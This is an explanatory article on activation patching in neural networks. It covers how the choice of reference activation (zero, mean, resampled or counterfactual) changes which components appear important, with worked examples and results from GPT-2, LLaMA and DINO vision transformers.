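# How the choice of reference activations shapes activation patching conclusions

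## Activation patching and the reference value it needs

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces one piece of its internal state with another value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts and steps a person can follow. Other names for it include causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

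Activation patching replaces an activation inside a network with another value, called the reference activation. This value can be zero, an average, the activation from a different input, or a constant found by optimisation. The choice of reference can change which components appear to matter.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything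 the earlier layers have added. For layer l and token i:

stream(l, i) = stream(l−1, i) + attention(l, i) + MLP(l, i)

The two added terms come from the two blocks in each layer. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head copies information from one token's stream only into the streams of later tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the early patching work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model turns into probabilities for the next token.

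An activation is any intermediate vector the model computes. A researcher can patch the whole residual stream at one layer and token, the output of one MLP block, the output of one head, or a single neuron. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the same layer. The model then recomputes all later layers from the altered sum.

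### Three runs and a difference

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the standard example. The model completes the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" and the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
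3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information that separates the two landmarks. The researcher then repeats the third run for every head, or every layer and token, and plots the results as a map of the model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser tool that lets non-experts patch activations by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. In one example, moving the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into a Colosseum prompt changes the answer from Rome to Paris.

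The run that supplies an activation is the donor, and the run that takes it in is the receiver. In the notation of causal inference, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, apply to this setting, the patched run is

M(x | do(a = r))

This stands for the output of model M on input x when the researcher forces activation a to take the value r, the reference. Given some metric m that turns an output into a number, the effect of the patch is

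effect = m[M(x | do(a = r))] − m[M(x)]

In the example, x is the Colosseum prompt and r is the value a took on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The second term comes from the ordinary run, in which a keeps its own value. So the effect is a comparison between r and the value a takes on x.

The usual metric is the logit difference, the score for the correct answer minus the score for a chosen wrong answer, here logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). A component that raises every city's score equally leaves it unchanged, which is useful for studying how the model picks between cities rather than how it knows to name a city at all. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer it because components add to the residual stream and the logit difference is close to linear in that stream, so a contribution of a given size changes the metric by about the same amount whatever the baseline. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise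 a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

This score can mislead. Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that breaks the model, so that it favours neither city, brings the difference to 0 and scores (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. That looks like half of the behaviour restored, though the patch may have carried no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual scores.

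### Noising and denoising

The three runs above are an example of denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the activation it replaces is necessary for the behaviour. The two methods can identify different components.

Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. Every component has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and only A is patched.

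| How C combines its inputs | Noising A (B stays at 1) | Denoising A (B stays at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing comes back |
| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing breaks | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour comes back |

The same holds for B. Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this and adds a third gate, in which C is the sum of its inputs. Noising and denoising both find the inputs of this gate. The paper also observes that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so missing the inputs of OR gates is the more common problem.

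Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces that blind spot to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then two causes that are each enough on their own both fail the test, because the effect still happens when only one of them is removed.

Denoising can also miss most of a chain of components while showing full recovery at one point in it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the results of the earlier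 steps.

### The IOI task, circuits and faithfulness

Many of the experiments on reference activations use indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. Researchers still use the task, as in the 2026 audit *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, partly because the answer is a single token and they can check new results against the earlier findings.

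Wang and colleagues found that the model predicts "Mary" by suppressing "John". Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) act at the end of the sentence, read that signal, and reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads, also at the end of the sentence, then copy the name they attend to, mostly "Mary", into the output. In all, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes, including a few negative name movers that make the correct answer less likely.

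These 26 heads are a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. To test such a claim, a researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with reference activations and measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's, which is called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit's mean logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. That percentage depends on the choice of reference activations, since every head outside the circuit needs its own r.

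Wang and colleagues found a real OR gate in the same study. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all the name mover heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over the copying. Anyone who noised the name movers and looked only at the output would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

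### How practice came to use several references

Early ablation studies mostly aimed to delete a component, so zero was the obvious replacement value. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, held units of image-recognition networks at a fixed value and measured the drop in accuracy. They tried both zero and each unit's average activation, and chose zero because the average did more damage. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the attention heads of a translation model one at a time. Of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention layers, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and removing half of those improved it. The paper concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model. It needs that qualification because removing heads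 one at a time can't distinguish a head that does nothing from one whose effect another head can also produce, as with the inputs of an OR gate.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) asked which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias, which deleting parts would not have isolated. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures become 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of this shift passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it would have had under "man". The reference is a matched counterfactual, an activation from an input that differs in one chosen property. The framework comes from causal inference, and Vig and colleagues illustrate it with a drug that affects a patient's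 health both directly and through a side effect, a headache that leads the patient to take aspirin. Like the aspirin, the neuron is an intermediate step that may carry part of the effect.

Using a matched counterfactual requires writing a suitable second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, avoided that by corrupting the original prompt with random noise. They gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and then restored clean activations one at a time to see which ones recovered the answer "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. This is denoising, so r is the clean activation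 and the noise determines the value it replaces. Zhang and Nanda later found signs that the noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms.

Later the same year, Wang and colleagues rejected zero for the IOI study. They called it "an arbitrary value", pointed out that later layers may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and reported that zeroing gave noisy results. For their knockouts they used mean ablation, averaging over sentences of the same template that contain three unrelated names. To discover the circuit, they instead patched in activations from individual three-name sentences. Four years earlier, another group had chosen zero over the mean because zero did less damage, but the two groups studied different networks, so neither choice shows which reference is better for the other network.

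Patching studies did not settle on a standard method. Miller and colleagues tabulated the choices made in seven well-known studies from 2020 to 2023, including the reference value, the direction of the patch and the token positions it covers, and no two studies used the same combination. More recent papers often state openly that their results depend on the reference value. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses one corrupted prompt that swaps the symbol of the correct option and another that swaps its content. It notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

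Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum prompt locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the ones that deal with the language of the sentence. A head that tracks only the language would show a large effect with the Italian activations and none with the Louvre activations, and both measurements would be correct. Mueller treats zeros and averages in the same way as activations from another prompt, since each is a value the component would not have taken on the original input. A claim that a head matters therefore needs to state the reference value, which could be the head's value on the Louvre prompt, its value on an Italian prompt, its average value across sentences, or zero.

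## What each reference removes and what it leaves in place

A reference value can remove some of the information in an activation and leave the rest. Splitting the activation into parts makes it easier to predict which information a reference will remove.

### Three parts of an activation

Suppose a researcher studies a set of inputs that fall into two classes, such as true statements and false ones. A component's activation on any input x is then the sum of three parts:

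activation(x) = constant part + class part + instance part

The constant part is the component's average activation over the whole set. The class part is the average over x's class minus the overall average. The instance part is the remainder, which averages to zero within each class. Any component's activation can be split this way, but the result depends on the inputs and labels the researcher chose. If every sentence in the set is English, for example, the constant part includes anything the component does in response to English. Adding Italian sentences would move that response out of the constant part.

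Two recent papers split activations in related ways. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) divides an activation into content, which varies from prompt to prompt, and substrate, most of which stays the same. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) takes two matched prompts, one true and one false, and divides a component's two activations into their midpoint and their difference.

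The constant part carries no information about the input, but later layers can still depend on it. This was one of Wang and colleagues' reasons for rejecting zero as a reference in the IOI study. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out that replacing such a value with zero could raise the error sharply and make it look as if information had been lost, even though a more typical constant would have done little harm.

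| Reference | Constant part | Class part | Instance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| Dataset mean | kept | deleted | deleted |
| Own-class mean | kept | kept | deleted |
| Opposite-class mean | kept | replaced with the other class's | deleted |
| Random donor | kept | replaced with the donor's, right or wrong | replaced with the donor's |
| Matched counterfactual that changes only the class | kept | replaced with the other class's | kept |
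| Optimised constant | replaced with a fitted value | deleted | deleted |

The table assumes that all classes are equally common. It has no row for Gaussian noising because the noise is added to the token embeddings, and its effect on each part depends on the layers in between.

Deleting an activation removes the information in it, but the replacement value may still affect later layers. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component and can therefore send a strong signal. It argues that using the mean comes closer to withholding information, because the mean is the most general estimate of an unseen value.

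Miller and colleagues give a clear example of a constant part in a tiny transformer that they compiled from a program instead of training. The model uses only token positions from one of its connections, and these are the same on every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection matters under that method, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy and has no effect.

### A worked example

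Take a model whose output is the sum of two components:

A = 4 + 2c + e

B = 4c

Here c is the class and e is a detail of the individual input. They are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A has a constant part of 4, a class part of 2c and an instance part of e, while B has only a class part, 4c. When c = e = +1, A is 7, B is 4 and the output is 11. The researcher replaces one component at a time and records how far the output drops.

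| Reference | A becomes | B becomes | Drop for A | Drop for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 | A |
| Dataset mean | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Own-class mean | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Opposite-class mean | 2 | −4 | 5 | 8 | B |
| Matched counterfactual (c flipped, e kept) | 3 | −4 | 4 | 8 | B |

Zero ranks A first because it removes everything in A, including the constant 4. The own-class mean also ranks A first, but because it removes only the instance part, which B lacks. The other three references keep the constant part and remove or reverse the class part, which is twice as large in B as in A. The opposite-class mean and the matched counterfactual differ by 1 on A because the counterfactual preserves e.

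Changing the mix of inputs used to compute the dataset mean can also change the ranking. If three quarters of the inputs had c = +1, the mean of A would be 5 and the mean of B would be 2, and both drops would be 2. With an even larger majority, A would rank first. An unbalanced mean contains some of the majority's class part, so for inputs in that majority it partly resembles an own-class mean.

Ahmad and colleagues put references on a common scale, which they call the dose:

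dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

In this formula, v is the reference, m is the midpoint of the component's values on the two matched prompts, and Δ is its value on the other-class prompt minus its clean value. A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the class signal, and −1 swaps in the value from the other-class prompt. For A, the clean value is 7 and the other-class value is 3, so m is 5, Δ is −4, and zero ablation has a dose of −2.5. For B, the values are 4 and −4, so m is 0 and zero ablation has a dose of 0. Zero ablation therefore removes B's class signal exactly but pushes A well past its value on the other-class prompt.

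They also found uneven doses in four trained open-weight language models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, where they studied a few neurons that carry much of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. The dataset mean was close to neutral on average, but its dose reached 5.1 in size on individual pairs. This happens when a pair's two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. A large dose on such a pair doesn't necessarily change the output much, but it does show that the dataset mean is far from a neutral value for that pair.

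### Random donors compared with the mean

A random donor gives A the value 7, 5, 3 or 1 with equal chance. On the example input the drops are 0, 2, 4 and 6, which average 3, the same as the drop under the dataset mean. For B, the donor's value is 4 or −4, so the drop is 0 or 8 and averages 4, which also matches the drop under the dataset mean. Resampling and mean ablation agree whenever the output is linear in the component, because the average of the outputs then equals the output at the average. They are still different operations, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, because mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many separate insertions.

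Neural networks contain many non-linear steps, which break the agreement. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, A − 4), the amount by which A exceeds 4, or 0 if it doesn't. On the example input this is 3.

- **Dataset mean:** A becomes 4, the next layer reads 0, and the cost is 3.
- **Random donors:** A becomes 7, 5, 3 or 1, the next layer reads 3, 1, 0 or 0, the average is 1, and the cost is 2.

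On an input where A is 1, the clean reading is 0. Patching in the mean leaves it at 0, but patching in random donors raises it to 1 on average. A researcher using the mean would find no effect, while one using random donors would find that A had been lowering the reading.

Even when the model is linear, the two methods can give different results because of the metric. If the researcher squares each change before averaging, replacing B with its mean gives 16, while random donors give 0 or 64, an average of 32. Any metric that penalises large errors more than proportionally will tend to make random donors look more damaging.

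Both effects may be at work in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ablated each of its attention heads and MLP blocks on the IOI task and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. For each component, they also fitted the constant that moved the predictions least. For the median component, this constant moved them 33.0% as far as the mean did and 17.7% as far as random resampling did, which suggests that resampling typically moved them further than the mean. They also show that the mean is the best constant when the model is linear in the component and the loss is squared error. The large gap between the mean and the fitted constant suggests that those conditions are far from holding here.

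Non-linearity also makes a component's measured effect depend on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this dependence an interaction effect in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and show that it accounts for the difference between noising and denoising. The interaction effect is zero when the later computation is linear, up to an added constant, over the range of values involved. In the worked example, swapping the class in A changes the output by 4 whether B has its clean or corrupted value. If the model applied a threshold to the sum of A and B, the size of that change could depend on B's value.

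### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the current input, and partial if it may depend on that input. Ablations that use zero, the dataset mean, random donors or optimised constants are total. Matched counterfactuals and Gaussian noising are partial, since both begin with the current input and alter it.

The own-class and opposite-class means are also partial, because the researcher needs the input's label to choose between them. A single class mean used for every input would be total. The same-template means in the IOI study were partial too, though they revealed only the template and its positions.

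After a total ablation, A carries no information about c or e. Under the opposite-class mean, A becomes 4 − 2c, which is 2 when c is +1 and 6 when c is −1, so a later layer could still recover the class perfectly by reading A the other way round. The matched counterfactual turns A into 4 − 2c + e, which also preserves e. The largest drops in the worked example, the 8s for B, therefore occur without any loss of class information. They come from false content, which Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than from deletion.

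Ahmad and colleagues derive a related limit for models in which later parts respond linearly. A reference that ignores the input's class can remove the class signal or shift the component's overall level, but it cannot reverse the signal, which requires a different replacement for each class. This limit also applies to random donors. In a balanced set, half of them carry the wrong class, but inputs of both classes receive the same mixture, so the later layers get no consistent signal in either direction. For the neurons in their study, the dose from random donors had a variance between 1.35 and 2.48, compared with 1 for an even choice between an unchanged value and a full swap.

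Li and Janson prefer total ablation because they want to know how well the model could perform without the component, and a counterfactual may leave behind information that helps the model. This objection is weaker when the question is whether the component carries the class. In that case, the researcher uses a matched prompt to keep e in place, so that the loss of e doesn't count towards the result.

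### Disagreement without an artifact

Each reference corresponds to a different causal question. Zeroing A shows what happens when A contributes nothing to the sum. Replacing A with the dataset mean shows what happens when A contributes its average amount regardless of the input, and the own-class mean shows what A adds beyond the class. The matched counterfactual shows how the output would change if A had responded to the other class and everything else had stayed the same. Two of these measurements can rank the components differently and both be correct.

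Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model whose components add up and whose output is linear. Patching a component changes the output in proportion to the donor's value minus the receiver's value, and deleting it changes the output in proportion to the receiver's value alone. Neither quantity limits the size of the other. One case of his construction has two components, each with the value −½ on the receiver and +1 on the donor, and a model that answers according to the sign of their sum:

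| Intervention on the receiver | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −½ − ½ = −1 | negative |
| Patch one component from the donor | 1 − ½ = ½ | positive |
| Delete one component | 0 − ½ = −½ | negative |

Patching either component flips the answer, but deleting either one leaves it unchanged, so a researcher could call both components decisive or dispensable depending on which method they used. The methods disagree even though nothing in the model repairs itself or behaves unusually. The theorem does not account for how deleting a head changes the inputs to later layers, and Khemais derives a separate correction for the MLP block in the head's own layer.

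Guo and colleagues found such a disagreement in GPT-2 small when they compared zeroing each of the model's 24 attention and MLP blocks with swapping in the block's activation from another prompt. They chose the other prompt from the ten with the most similar answer margins and attribution scores, so it could concern an entirely different fact. On factual questions, the first MLP block ranked first of the 24 under swapping and ninth under zeroing. In one case, they gave the model "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and swapped in that block's activation from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th.

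Their explanation is that a swap cancels the part of the activation that stays the same across prompts, while zeroing removes both that part and the part that varies. Their metric averages squared changes. Over all inputs in the worked example, A scores 10 when swapped with random donors and 21 when zeroed, because it has a large constant part. B has no constant part, and it scores 32 when swapped and 16 when zeroed. Guo and colleagues found that the first MLP block behaved like B on factual questions and like A on the IOI task, so which method scores higher depends on the task as well as the component.

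They also repeated the factual comparison with the mean instead of zero as the reference, and swapping again did more damage. This only weakly supports their explanation, because in a linear model random swaps always score twice as high as the mean on a squared metric, whatever the component does.

Li and Janson ranked the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small by how much ablating each one hurt performance on the IOI task. They compared the ranking from each ablation method with the ranking from counterfactual prompts, using a score where 1 means identical order. The dataset mean scored 0.825 and random resampling 0.828, while zero ablation, which also deletes the constant part, scored 0.590.

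## Zero ablation

Zero ablation is the easiest intervention to run because it needs no second prompt or dataset. Its results are harder to interpret because removing a component's whole output also changes how later layers process the rest.

### Effects on later layers

Zeroing a component deletes its constant part. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how much a constant can matter. For a short sentence, the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B at one layer contains about 40,000 numbers, at most four of them enormous. The largest averages about 2,557 across inputs, with a standard deviation of 141, while the typical magnitude is about 0.2.

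Setting these four numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same numbers to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. This suggests that the model's performance depends on the numbers' average values and hardly on their small variations from input to input.

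In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a much wider set of models. Substituting the averages did almost no harm in any of them, but the effect of zeroing varied widely. It raised Mistral 7B's perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million, but Phi-4's only from 6.08 to 6.23. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would break. Both teams altered single entries of the stream, but zeroing a component that writes such a constant would also remove it.

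Zeroing a component also rescales the contributions of other components, through normalisation. Before each block, most current models divide the residual stream vector by its root mean square. Suppose the vector at one token is (12, 3, 4), with length 13, and a single head supplies the 12. Zeroing the head leaves (0, 3, 4), whose length is 5, so after normalisation the 3 and the 4 are 13/5 = 2.6 times as large as before. If the head's average output is 11, mean ablation gives a length of about 12.1, and the same two entries grow by only about 8%. GPT-2 first subtracts the average of the entries, but then rescales them similarly.

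Later components can also respond to the lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues found neurons and other directions in their four models, which they call counterweights, that normally push against the true-or-false verdict of an earlier neuron. As the earlier neuron's signal weakens, the opposition weakens in proportion, and after a large enough intervention a counterweight supports the verdict it used to oppose. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 52 behaved this way. Zeroing the earlier neuron therefore removes its signal but also weakens or reverses the counterweights' opposition, so the drop in the output can understate what the neuron contributes. The change in the counterweights depends on the size of the intervention, which under zeroing differs for each pair of prompts.

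Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of this compensation. They measured this using swaps between true and false statements, which need not shrink the residual stream, so the limit may not hold for the rescaling that follows when a researcher zeroes a large constant.

During training, the later layers never received a residual stream with this output missing. Their response may therefore mostly reflect how they handle an unfamiliar input rather than what the component usually does.

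### When zero is a meaningful value

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The attention weights of a head, for example, always add up to 1, so the head must copy something even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. Sun and colleagues found that models direct much of their attention to the few tokens with enormous activations, and that heads copy nearly the same thing from those tokens at every position. When nothing in the text is relevant to such a head, its output is therefore closer to a constant vector than to zero.

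Zero is an ordinary value for units that are usually off. The clearest examples are the units of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to re-express a model's activations using many rarely active units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 units per layer, of which around 100 are active on a typical token. Each unit outputs exactly zero unless its input passes a threshold, so setting one to zero puts it in its most common state. Setting hundreds to zero together could still produce a combination that no real input causes.

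Many MLP neurons also have a gate that holds their output near zero when closed, so zero is a common value for them. But it can still carry information. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on true statements and 0 on false ones. Zeroing it on a true statement gives a dose of −1, which fully swaps its output to the value for "false". On a false statement, the dose is +1 and nothing changes.

Zero is also the right value when an engineer plans to delete the component, for example to make a model smaller, because zero ablation directly measures the pruned model's performance. The engineer could instead replace the component with a fixed vector equal to its average output, which takes very little compute, and the mean-ablated score would show whether that was worth doing.

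### Register tokens in DINO vision transformers

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tests how far zeroing can mislead. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image. Some models add register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image and give the model a place to store global information. Without them, large models tend to store it in patch tokens, which damages the information about those patches.

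The study covered DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four, each in a small version with about 21 million parameters and a larger one with about 86 million. Parodi and colleagues kept the models fixed and used their final-layer outputs for several tasks. For classification, a linear classifier chose among 1,000 kinds of object. For correspondence, they matched patches between two altered views of the same image. For segmentation, a linear classifier labelled each patch with the object it showed.

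They replaced the registers after every block so that later blocks could not rebuild them. They tried four replacements: zeros, each layer's average register values over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance as the real registers, and registers shuffled between images. They shuffled separately at each layer, so a register's values at successive layers usually came from different images. The scores below are percentages for the small models, with DINOv2 before the slash and DINOv3 after it.

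| Registers replaced with | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmodified model) | 67.3 / 62.0 | 69.1 / 78.9 | 71.3 / 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 / 25.4 | 64.3 / 57.8 | 61.7 / 47.6 |
| Averages | 67.0 / 62.1 | 68.8 / 78.8 | 71.6 / 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 / 62.0 | 68.7 / 78.7 | 71.5 / 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 / 62.0 | 68.5 / 78.6 | 71.2 / 78.6 |

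Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's score by 36.6 points on classification and 30.9 on segmentation. No other replacement lowered the score of DINOv2 or DINOv3 by as much as one point. The larger models showed the same pattern. Zeroing cut the larger DINOv3's classification score from 73.3% to 36.8%, while the other replacements left it at 73.4%. Finding the other view of an image among 2,000 images depended little on the registers, since zeroing them lowered DINOv2's score by only 0.6 points.

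These tasks depend on what registers have in common across images, not on information about each image. With shuffled registers, the scores barely change even though the registers contain information about the wrong images. A researcher who ran only the zero condition could reasonably conclude instead that the tasks depend on the information registers hold about each image.

The damage from zeroing also grows with depth. Parodi and colleagues compared the attention patterns of the altered and unaltered models using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two patterns are identical. When they zeroed the registers in the small DINOv3, the divergence rose from 0 at the first layer to 0.177 at the last, compared with 0.001 when they used averages.

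They attribute the damage to zero vectors being unlike anything the registers normally contain. A simpler explanation is that zeroing deletes a constant the model uses. Earlier, in 2024, Sun and colleagues replaced DINOv2's registers with their averages at every layer in four model sizes, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.2 points. They concluded that registers work as learned biases. Under both explanations, averages should restore performance, so these experiments can't distinguish between them. Zero vectors don't always do this much damage, though. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered the small models' scores by at most one point and the larger models' by at most 2.3.

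The evidence is stronger for DINOv2 than for DINOv3. A replacement tests dependence on content only if it changes something, and in DINOv3 each of the three milder replacements barely changed the patch features. Their cosine similarity with the originals was at least 0.998, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In DINOv2 the similarity was about 0.95 to 0.96, so the model tolerated a larger change. The results come from fixed models with simple classifiers on top, and Parodi and colleagues leave open whether register content would matter after fine-tuning.

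Replacing the CLS token with its average, by contrast, reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes and the same as zeroing it. So substituting averages doesn't preserve performance for every token. But this result was almost certain in advance, because the classifier takes the CLS token as input and must give every image the same label if that token is always identical. The comparison only confirms that the CLS token carries information specific to the image.

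Parodi and colleagues also report that registers protect the patch tokens from damage to the CLS token. Zeroing CLS lowered the small DINOv2's segmentation score by 37.1 points without registers and by only 0.7 with them. Because this comparison relies on zeroing, some of the 37.1-point drop may come from removing a constant in the CLS token, as happened when the registers were zeroed.

### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

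A researcher can also zero the wrong thing by mistake. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this error in an existing program for zeroing attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much it changed the results.

Each of the 12 heads in an attention block produces 64 numbers. The block joins them into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, before adding the result to the residual stream. Leaving out a fixed bias term, this is

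block output = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + W₁₂h₁₂

where h₃, for example, is what head 3 produces and W₃ is the part of the matrix that acts on it. Setting h₃ to zero before the projection removes head 3 and nothing else. The faulty program instead zeroed the third group of 64 numbers in the block's output. By that point every number is a mixture of all 12 heads, so the program deleted a slice of each head's contribution and left most of head 3's in place.

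Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model reads four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. Inserting a mean at the wrong point would mix the heads in the same way, so the error does not come from using zero as the reference.

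Accuracy was also a problem as a metric. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. A score of zero can't fall, so on accuracy alone any head would appear irrelevant to arithmetic. On copying, ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall in both cases.

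Huang used half of the copying examples to pick the five heads whose removal hurt most, then measured those heads on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 random sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. No random set had as large an average drop as the chosen five.

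Zeroing the same five heads also lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by about 0.27, a drop that accuracy would not have shown. The difference between the two tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not convincingly (p = 0.078), and it weakened in a larger rerun planned in advance (p = 0.274). The equivalent test in DistilGPT2 did find a clear preference for copying (p = 0.001). For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports the claim that these heads matter for copying, but not the stronger claim that they are specialized for it.

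The random sets show that the effect is larger than the general harm of zeroing a head. They can't rule out that the five chosen heads have unusually large constant parts, because zeroing a random head with a small constant part would do little damage. Mean ablation of the same five heads would test this, and Huang calls it a natural check that the study did not include.

### The case for zeroing

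Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) give the most careful defence of zero ablation in *Thinking Sparks!*. They looked for attention heads that become active when developers train a language model to reason step by step, and tested groups of roughly five to ten heads by zeroing them. They accept that replacing activations with a mean or counterfactual value is often better in a controlled setting such as the IOI task. But they wanted to measure how a benchmark score changes when a group of heads is switched off completely, and they treat a large drop only as evidence that the group is necessary under complete removal.

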